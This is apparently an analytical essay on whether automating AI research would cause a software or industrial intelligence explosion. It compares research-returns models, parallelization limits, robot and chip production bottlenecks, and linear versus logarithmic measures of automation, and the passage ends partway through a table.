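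When experiments are queuing for compute, more compute would help, but better researchers might also shorten the queue by cancelling experiments that aren't worth running. The slow-corporation argument is most useful against people who assume, without giving a reason, that extra labour stops mattering at about the amount companies have now. It supports a particular figure, such as 10 or 20, only if σ is close to 1.

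### Work that has to happen in order

A company can buy more compute, but some delays would remain even if it had plenty. Suppose a project takes 50 weeks, with 40 weeks of thinking and coding and five two-week experiments that each depend on the result of the one before. Unlimited AI labour would cut the project to ten weeks, a speed-up of 5. More chips would allow other experiments to run at the same time, but they wouldn't shorten the sequence if each experiment already used as many chips as it could. An AI with better judgement might need only three experiments, which would cut the project to six weeks and raise the speed-up to about 8.

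Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, makes a broader argument from limits of this kind. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) rejects the usual growth models' assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding improvements, installing them and testing them.

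In Trammell's model, effective research input is either the researchers and equipment available or the amount that current "parallelization technology" can put to use at once, whichever is smaller. This technology includes anything that helps divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that lets a team of AI agents share a project. Trammell thinks this technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers mattered more. Automation could reverse that by increasing the number of researchers very quickly.

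Progress after full automation depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research input, the limit never matters. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress explodes later than the usual models predict. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

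AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model also tend to think alike, which is consistent with how little the agents' methods varied in Anthropic's study. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

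Waiting times may be even longer for AI that has to work in the physical world. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of robotics, where data is slow to collect no matter how many AI researchers are waiting for it.

None of this rules out an explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent one if task automation advances fast enough. Trammell himself expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and argues mainly that the usual evidence can't predict when. He says that economists and forecasters have left limits on parallel work out of their models, and that hardly anyone has tried to measure those limits.

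He proposes giving groups of AI agents of increasing size the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT (a small language model) more efficient to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and measure how much that size changes. The time is fixed because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, and researchers could otherwise mistake that slowdown for an effect of crowding.

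## Working out whether the speed-up feeds itself

If AI doubles the speed of research and the speed-up stays at that level, a company makes ten years of progress in five, but there is no intelligence explosion. For acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to bring the next one sooner, without any more people or computing power. I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that it might not, because ideas get harder to find and research may be limited by something other than intelligence.

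### When AI does all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) has a toy model of these forces. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes two papers. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and four after the next doubling. But each doubling takes more papers than the one before. The table compares a case where the number of papers needed triples with each doubling to one where it grows by 50%.

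| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if the number triples | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if the number grows by half | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The workforce doubles each time, so progress slows if the work needed more than doubles and speeds up if the work grows by less than that. If progress speeds up, the doublings take eight months in total, however many there are.

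Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Write *A* for algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of computing power yields) and *L* for research labour. Leaving out a constant,

increase in *A* per year = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is lower, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

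growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ / *A*^β.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A* and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). The growth rate then rises as AI improves only if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β is greater than 1.

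The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model it is 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. When returns are below 1, a company could dismiss its last human researcher, speed up sharply, and then slow down month by month. At returns of 0.7, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 35% longer than the one before.

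### How large the returns are

We can estimate the returns before full automation. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose, the extra researchers must have just made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The returns are then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, the returns were 1.5.

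Forethought collected estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. The typical algorithm in one survey became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4. Forethought puts more weight on image recognition, but the estimates for that field range from 0.8 to 2.4.

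Forethought then makes three adjustments. Counting gains from fine-tuning and from ways of running a model faster, as well as from better training methods, might double the returns. Counting new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double them again. Together these give a best guess of 1 to 4. The third adjustment is downward, because computing power grew throughout the period of the estimates. Some of the progress that looks like the work of researchers may therefore have come from more and bigger experiments. The growth in computing power also let researchers keep moving to new scales, where nobody had yet looked for the easy improvements. With the stock of chips fixed, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

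All three adjustments are judgements, though the size of the third is easy to defend. If labour and experiment compute contribute equally and both used to grow at the same pace, holding compute fixed halves the returns (at σ = 1). The upward adjustments are less well supported. Without them, the image-recognition figure would fall from 1.4 to 0.7 once compute stopped growing, which is too low to sustain an intelligence explosion.

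Forethought's later central estimate of the returns is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The evidence slightly favours returns above 1, but these data probably don't justify confidence either way.

### When people still do part of the research

Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the research tasks and people do the rest. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, then research effort is AI's labour to the power *f* times people's labour to the power 1 − *f*. People's labour is fixed and AI's grows in proportion to *A*, so effort grows as *A*^*f*. Putting that into the Jones equation gives

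growth rate of *A*, proportional to *A*^(λ*f* − β).

The growth rate rises with *A* when *f* is greater than β/λ, which is 1 divided by the returns to research.

| Returns to research | Share of research AI must do |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Even 100% is too little |
| 1.2 | 83% |
| 1.4 | 71% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |

Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on the linear measure. With returns of 1.2, going from 80% to 90% starts a self-sustaining acceleration, although it adds only 0.3 nines. Going from 90% to 99% adds a whole nine but only strengthens that acceleration. The table also gives a reason to doubt the highest estimates of returns. By some of the earlier estimates of hours saved, Anthropic passed 25% in August 2026, so someone who believes that returns are 4 and σ is 1 should expect the acceleration to have started there.

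If σ is below 1, the tasks that only people can do eventually become the bottleneck, as they did with free AI in the earlier calculation. For a fixed *f*, research effort can only grow to a certain limit, however efficient AI becomes. Once effort stops growing, the growth rate falls because ideas continue to get harder to find.

A long acceleration could still come first, and the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* can be used to calculate how long it would last. In it, AI and people can replace each other on automated tasks, and people move to whatever work needs them most. At best, 1% more AI labour then adds *f*% to research effort, so *f* still has to exceed β/λ for the acceleration to start. Later, as AI labour becomes abundant, each further 1% adds less, and the acceleration ends. The table assumes returns of 1.2 and σ = 0.5.

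| Share automated | Nines | AI labour, as a multiple of human labour, while progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7 | Never accelerates |
| 90% | 1 | From 5 to 16 |
| 99% | 2 | From 5 to about 2,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | From 5 to about 200,000 |

If the share of automation is fixed, the percentage determines whether the acceleration can start, and the number of nines determines how far it goes. By the time the acceleration ends, research effort is about 17 times what the staff could manage alone at 90% automation, and about 1,700 times at 99%. Most people would call the second case an explosion, even though it stops.

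For the acceleration to last indefinitely, AI has to keep taking over more of the tasks as it improves. Suppose the remaining human share shrinks in proportion to 1/*A*^μ. The limit that people place on research effort is proportional to (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ)), so it now grows as *A*^(μ/(1 − σ)). It grows fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of ideas if

λμ/(1 − σ) > β.

With returns of 1.2 and σ = 0.5, μ has to exceed 0.42. The remaining human share must then shrink by at least a quarter each time efficiency doubles, which is equivalent to adding 0.42 nines for each tenfold gain in efficiency. At σ = 0, it must shrink by 44% per doubling. The requirement is the same at 90% automated as at 99.9%, because it depends on the proportion of the *remaining* human work that AI takes over. This is the strongest mathematical reason to prefer the logarithmic measure for judging an explosion,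 but it applies to how fast nines accumulate rather than how many there are.

### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026 by GovAI researcher Karthik Tadepalli, gives two conditions for the speed-up to feed itself. The capability condition is the inequality just derived. The efficiency condition is that the amount of work AI does per chip on tasks it has already taken over must also grow fast enough. This is the returns-above-1 condition from full automation, applied to the efficiency of running AI instead of training it. Both conditions must hold, however far one of them is exceeded.

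Efficiency gains alone are not enough, because people still have to do the last few tasks while everything else waits. Nor are gains in capability, because the supply of chips limits how much work AI can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. If AI learns to do more kinds of task but needs just as much computing power for each one, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Its research effort can never exceed that of 2,000 people, even as the share of tasks automated rises to 99%, 99.9% and beyond.

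Tadepalli expresses each condition as a number that must exceed 1. His baseline for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. In his calculation, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. For capability, his baseline is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only how far published estimates disagree.

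The efficiency figure depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli mentions that the number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that figure would give returns of about 4.4. If experiment compute counts as an input alongside staff, effort grows faster and the returns fall to 0.8.

The numerator is just as uncertain. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, and the rest to three studies of training. Two of those studies agree fairly well with the price data. The third, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examined a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and attributed most of it to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Changes that didn't depend on scale produced only a 2.6-fold gain. If that is the right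 figure for a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing, efficiency returns would be around 0.1 and there would be no explosion.

#### Converting task length into nines

Nobody outside the AI companies has a task-by-task record of what AI has automated, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. The horizon is the length of task that an AI completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and no longer ones. He uses METR's tasks to estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks. In his baseline estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

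At that pace the remaining human share would shrink more than tenfold a year. By contrast, Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the whole economy was one nine in more than a century. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the horizon's growth to better software. The rest came from extra computing power and wouldn't continue with a fixed stock of chips. Software alone would add about half a nine a year.

The 60% figure is based on the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours. Including tasks that took one to four hours reduces it to 30%. That change alone would leave the capability number above 1, at about 1.4, but also setting σ = 0 would lower it to about 0.5.

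A bigger problem is that length may be the wrong way to rank research tasks. An experienced researcher might take an hour to choose which of two training methods to scale up and a week to fix a slow data pipeline, so in Tadepalli's calculation AI takes over the choice first. Someone who thinks the top contributors determine how fast research moves would expect AI to take over the pipeline work first, and would think the calculation makes each nine of automation too easy to reach. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model also leaves out explosions driven by superhuman research taste, because it counts AI that chooses experiments better than any person as a gain in efficiency on one task.

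Despite all this, his ranking of the two conditions is useful. Efficiency was the more restrictive condition in 80% of the draws, and learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability may matter more than the share of research that AI can do, which gets most of the attention.

### How much research each point of ability buys

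Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough today. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

1. The returns to research, which they take to be 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year.
2. The number of points that better algorithms add to the index. Judging by how scores rise with training compute, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
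3. The percentage by which each extra point raises research effort.

The loop sustains itself if doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to increase research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research 15% more productive.

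To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't show that AI made engineers any faster, so they treat its effect as zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In an April 2026 survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), less than the 15% per point that would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

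The calculation helps show what one would need to know, but it is a weak measurement. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about one model, while the 16 points are for another. Finally, it covers only people's work, which is one part of research effort. If labour is a third of the cost of research and σ is 1, a fourfold gain for staff raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

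Those problems all suggest the loop is weaker than the 9% figure implies, except the mismatch between models, which could go either way. But averaging over the whole period could hide a stronger loop. If the last eight of the 16 points brought the entire fourfold gain, each of them would have raised productivity by 19%, and the loop would already sustain itself. If every point instead added the same absolute amount of productivity, the latest would have raised it by only about 5%, and the next would raise it by less. The survey and the 16 points fit either history equally well. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

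The 15% could be wrong too. One estimate they cite puts algorithmic efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, that would raise the returns to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, and progress hasn't sped up to match, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

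#### Accelerations that fade

A loop that passes the test today can fail it later. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Once AI has cut that process's computing power to almost nothing, the total has fallen by about half and AI can reduce it little further. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and least with new model designs.

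They also consider an acceleration that never reaches most of the economy. AI might become extremely good at the narrow skills that improve algorithms without improving nearly as much at law, management or biology. The feedback condition would still hold, because it depends only on the abilities that contribute to AI research.

### Loops that run through money and chips

All these conditions hold computing power fixed. In practice, better AI earns money, and companies spend some of that money on chips and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues treat AI as one sector in an economy-wide loop and work out the general condition for systems like this. Cunningham and colleagues restate that condition for AI research.

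The table gives an invented example with two quantities that accumulate, algorithmic efficiency and computing power. Each entry is the percentage by which one quantity's growth, measured in absolute units per year, increases when there is 1% more of that quantity or of the other.

| | 1% more efficiency | 1% more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency improves faster by | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Computing power accumulates faster by | 0.4% | 0.6% |

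Neither efficiency nor computing power can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 and 0.6 are both below 1. But if efficiency is 5% higher and computing power is 4% higher, efficiency improves 5.5% faster (0.7 × 5 + 0.5 × 4) and computing power accumulates 4.4% faster (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4). Each rate has risen by 1.1 times the percentage increase in its level, so both percentage growth rates go up and the system accelerates.

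The number 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue. For the speed-up to feed itself, this number must exceed 1, however many rows and columns the table has. Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can therefore sustain one together, and the percentage of research that is automated, by either measure, is only part of the answer. This kind of acceleration needs factories and power stations as well as ideas, so it will probably be slower than one that runs on software alone.

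### Growth without limit

In the Jones equation, every improvement takes effect as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, an improvement takes effect only after a company has trained the next model or changed the current one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord asks what happens to an explosion when each cycle of the feedback loop takes a definite amount of time.

He proves that ability grows without limit in finite time only under two conditions, which together are also sufficient:

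- The times taken by all the cycles, added together, come to a finite total.
- The gains from all the cycles, added together, have no upper limit.

The proof has two cases. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the total time is finite, infinitely many cycles fit within it, and even small gains are enough as long as their sum grows without bound.

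The time per cycle therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough that all the cycles add up to a finite time. As with the doublings described earlier, cycles of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (1/*n* years for the *n*th) don't shrink fast enough, even if ability multiplies by an enormous factor in each one. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years instead, the cycles do add up to a finite time, and ability grows without limit within it, even if the *n*th cycle adds only 1/*n* to ability.

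Forethought argues that AI can address the problem of long training runs by shortening them. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company might use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Ord accepts that cycles can get much shorter but thinks each kind of cycle will reach a minimum length. AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but it soon runs out of useful changes unless somebody also improves the underlying model.

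With a minimum cycle time, the growth curve can't become vertical, but growth can still be very fast. If AI's efficiency doubled every week, it would rise by a factor of more than a thousand trillion in a year. Ord expects roughly this pattern, though not necessarily these numbers: growth accelerates while cycles shorten, continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, then levels off at some limit.

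His result also weakens the tests in the rest of this section. Returns above 1, measured over a few years, are evidence that progress will accelerate for a while, but they can't establish that it will accelerate without end. That depends on how returns and cycle times change at levels of ability that nobody has reached.

### Logarithmic returns to intelligence

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, made the argument from logarithmic returns in the Princeton blog post mentioned earlier. With such returns, a machine a million times as intelligent as the first would improve only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent, so intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. As evidence, Felten cites the ratings of chess programs, which have risen roughly linearly while computers became exponentially faster.

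The mathematics is right, but chess doesn't establish the premise. As Ord's paper explains, the usual chess rating (Elo) is itself a logarithm. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither the rating nor the odds measure how good the program would be at designing a better chess program, and the argument depends on that ability.

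Changing the scale doesn't change whether an explosion happens. If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. The same is true of any two measures that can only become infinite together, but some measures can become infinite while others stay finite. For example, the number of nines goes to infinity when AI takes over the last research task, while the share automated only reaches 100%. An infinite number of nines therefore doesn't imply infinite ability, and if a plot of automation in nines goes vertical, that may be an effect of the scale.

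Another reply to Felten is that AI can speed up research without becoming more intelligent. When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The condition for full automation relies only on this increase in the number of researchers, so it applies whether or not returns to intelligence are logarithmic.

That reply works only if more researchers can substitute for better ones, and Tadepalli shares the doubt raised earlier about replacing Einstein with average physicists. If they can't, cheaper copies of the same AI eventually stop helping, and an explosion requires AI that keeps getting better at the hardest parts of research. Felten would then be right to ask how much each gain in intelligence helps with the next one, but chess ratings can't be used to answer that question.

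## Including the workforce outside the laboratory

The percentages so far have mostly described people who work at AI companies. Those people depend on many more who mine metals, build factories, maintain data centres and design chips. The LessWrong commenter who wrote about the 1,000-person crew wanted to count these workers too. The commenter thought technology advances mostly through hard work, so automating that work would transform the world even if no AI could replace an elite researcher.

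### What automating 90% of industry would allow

Suppose machines take over 90% of the hours in mining, construction and manufacturing. If the people they replace can all move to the remaining 10% of the work, that work has ten times as many people as before, so industry can grow tenfold before it runs short of workers. At 99%, it can grow 100-fold. AI researchers then have far more hardware to work with, even though their own work is no easier to automate than before.

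These multiples are 1/(1 − *f*) again, so each nine raises the ceiling tenfold, and the commenter's own numbers fit the logarithmic measure. The best argument for the linear measure is that an industry that has automated 90% of its work has no use for a second nine until it has grown nearly tenfold, which takes years of building. Until then, the number of workers freed by automation matters more. Automating the first 90% of the work frees 900 of every 1,000 workers, while automating the next 9% frees only 90.

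*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates a similar limit. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

Binder also estimates how fast the growth could be. The American government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it owns. Binder replaces the workers in these tables with robots and computer chips, which the same industries can make. A method from the mathematician John von Neumann then gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together if they reinvest everything they produce. At that rate, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years when Binder includes construction delays. If half the output goes to consumers, it doubles every 20 months.

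Growth is slower today because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also concludes that automating production alone would transform growth, because machines could then make more machines.

The yearly doubling uses production methods from 2017 and needs no new inventions. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder assumes that factories adapt to robot labour and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. All of these figures assume AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. The figures therefore describe a fully automated economy. A 90% automated economy would grow as fast only while human labour did not limit its growth.

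### From cheaper labour to more computing power

The industrial route to better AI starts with robots making labour cheaper, which leads to more factories and power stations. Some of those factories make chips, which run larger experiments and more AI researchers. The better AI that results can control better robots.

Although making enough robots is difficult, the first step looks attractive to investors. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. If it replaces one person on a 40-hour week, that takes about 25 weeks. Both figures leave out electricity and repairs.

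Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The number of robots of established kinds is growing far more slowly. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), 4.66 million industrial robots were in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years.

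Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to see how quickly a sudden demand for robots could change this. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to go from almost nothing to a full industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. The scarcest parts for humanoids are reducers, the precision gears in the joints. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

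The first three rows of the table use estimates from Denain and Rivière and from Binder. The last two are rougher.

| Step | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Making robots in large numbers | About three years from a surge in demand to 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, if things go well | Reducers and new factories |
| Building an ordinary factory | 6 to 9 months at best in China, two years or more in most Western countries | Construction and installing equipment |
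| Doubling the electricity supply | About four years, then two more to double it again | The amount of equipment that generation needs |
| Building a factory for advanced chips | Usually several years | Clean rooms and specialised machines |
| Turning more chips into better AI | Months for a large training run | Slow experiments and harder ideas |

Ten million humanoids working around the clock could replace about 42 million people on 40-hour weeks, if each robot worked as fast as a person. Billions of people do physical work, so even a successful build-up would replace only a small fraction of them by its third year. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build other robots. Such robots would shorten later steps more than early ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts a gradual start, because people have to help build the first capable robots. It predicts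 that each later doubling of the factories would more than double output, because the larger population of AIs would find ways to make production more efficient.

Electricity supply shows how long the second nine could be delayed. If supply doubled in four years, again in two, and then once a year, it would take a little over seven years to reach ten times today's level. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* finds that, with current technology, energy limits growth more than any other sector because power stations take so long to produce enough to replace themselves. Cheap oil would run out after severalfold growth, and an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

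Binder is less worried about minerals, because mining is only about 1% of output. A commenter under *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* was more worried about gold and silver, and calculated that extracting today's quantities from common rock would cost more than the output of the entire economy. Manufacturers would use less of both metals as prices rose, but gold is fairly important in electronics.

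A company can improve its software without any of this construction, so a software feedback loop could repeat many times before the first robot-built power station opened. But this route relies on a fixed stock of chips, which may limit how much extra AI labour can help. If the stock of chips instead grew tenfold and AI did all the research, the company could run ten times as many researchers and ten times as many experiments. Apart from duplicated work, research would then be ten times as fast at any elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments.

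More hardware would therefore help most once software had stalled. But computing power might not grow any faster than it does now. The computing power used for AI experiments was already growing three- to fourfold a year when Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* appeared, whereas Binder's automated economy doubles each year. AI companies can outpace the economy because they still use a small share of its factories and electricity and can buy more. An industrial explosion would let them keep growing after they had bought most of what was available.

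### Erdil and Barnett on the value of research

In the Epoch AI article, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will speed up economic growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs, and that automated research will contribute much less. American labour productivity grew by around 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In official statistics, research funded by private firms accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about as much again, so research explains roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

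They also compare the effects of increasing each input. One per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they think is around five times the effect of 1% more research. But the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Research therefore has a fifth of the effect for a twentieth of the wage bill. This implies that an extra dollar's worth of labour raises output about four times as much in research as elsewhere, or somewhat less if research equipment accounts for part of the effect.

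Their figures favour broad automation when there are enough AI workers to do everything, and research when AI workers are scarce. Companies may still use them for ordinary work first because, as Erdil and Barnett point out, most of the benefit of research goes to someone other than the company that pays for it.

Their second argument is that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. This argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers.

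*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research might be automated before other remote work. AI researchers are expensive, so even costly AI could replace them profitably. Bad ideas in research also do less harm than mistakes in surgery, and few regulations require a person to do the research. AI companies already know the job and have records of how their staff do it. The reply adds that governments may care more about chip design, cyber operations and weapons than about growth, and might automate research in those fields first.

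Erdil and Barnett argue that a lack of compute would hold back a runaway in software, and they support this with the elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. They also point out that software libraries and coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without an explosion of progress. A commenter on their reply objected that automated coding had only recently become really good, and that many organisations hadn't yet adopted it or changed how they work.

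The productivity figures are good evidence about where most of AI's economic value will come from, but much weaker evidence about take-off speed. A few thousand people at AI companies could double the efficiency of AI several times while barely affecting national output. The figures also come from decades when research effort grew slowly, so we can't infer from them what a thousandfold increase would do.

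The forum reply's most useful criticism is that Erdil and Barnett leave out a feedback loop between software and heavy industry. AI could improve chip technology so that each factory produces more computing power, without anyone first automating mines and building sites.

### A singularity with 5% automation elsewhere

Davidson and colleagues model such connections between sectors. In their model, an advance in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. They ran a simple simulation with parameters chosen to fit trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years.

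The six-year estimate counts from the point when software research is fully automated, not from today. It also assumes that the trends hold at levels of ability far beyond the data. By Ord's argument, growth can't become literally infinite if factories have a minimum construction time. And if tasks can't easily replace one another, the 5% can't stay at 5% for long, because the other 95% of the work would become a bottleneck.

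This result supports counting people outside the laboratory only if each sector is counted separately. Five per cent is 0.02 nines, so by either measure most sectors in the simulation have barely begun to automate. Few people work on AI software, so the average for the entire economy would be only slightly above 5%, and someone tracking it would have almost no warning.

### Bypassing slow suppliers

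The LessWrong commenter who preferred the log scale answered the argument from the wider workforce by saying that faster companies will bypass slow ones, as AI companies might bypass Nvidia by making their own chips. Over time this removes the slow contributors, and the pace depends on the most capable ones left, whom nobody can replace.

Chip design fits this argument well. Google has designed its own AI chips for about a decade, and Amazon designs some too, so Nvidia's customers already have alternatives. Designers do most of their work on computers, where AI can help without waiting for robots. A design that gets twice as much computing power from each silicon wafer adds as much as a second factory would, and it can be ready sooner. If the remaining difficulty is finding such designs, a few excellent engineers may well determine how fast chips improve, and automating most of the routine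 checking would help mainly by giving them more time.

Manufacturing is harder to bypass. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, so a company that bypasses Nvidia usually still depends on the same factories. Those factories need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. An AI company that found ASML too slow would have to wait for now, because the alternative is learning to build a machine that no other company sells.

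Two of the most capable institutions in the world are the bottleneck, which also seems at first to favour the logarithmic side, but adding capacity there takes more clean rooms, machines and trained technicians as well as brilliant engineers. Chip factories already use robots to carry wafers, so automating the labour inside them would probably save little. Automating construction and the many suppliers of parts could do more, which fits the linear side's point that the work of people whom AI researchers don't see also matters.

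How much automation raises output depends on whether the people it frees can do the remaining work. The tenfold growth at 90% automation assumes that they can. If the last 10% consists of aligning mirrors in lithography machines, a former miner needs years of training before they can help, and if nobody can move into that work, tenfold growth is no longer possible. Bypassing has the same weakness, because it also requires people who can take over the work. Where training is possible, an AI company short of chips would probably gain more from 1,000 new technicians at its suppliers than from one more excellent chip designer.

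## Estimating take-off speed under each measure

Forecasting take-off speed requires estimating how much of the work AI will do at each date and what effect that will have. Hardly anyone has good enough data to estimate the dates, so most forecasters assume that some measure of automation will keep rising at a steady rate. Their choice of measure can change the forecast by years.

The table follows two hypothetical companies that both reach 90% automation of their research in year 9. At the first, the share automated, *f*, starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a year. At the second, the number of nines rises by a constant amount each year. The speed-up is calculated as 1/(1 − *f*), which assumes that AI's part of the work takes no time.

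| Year | First company: share | First company: speed-up | Second company: share | Second company: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 23% | 1.3 |
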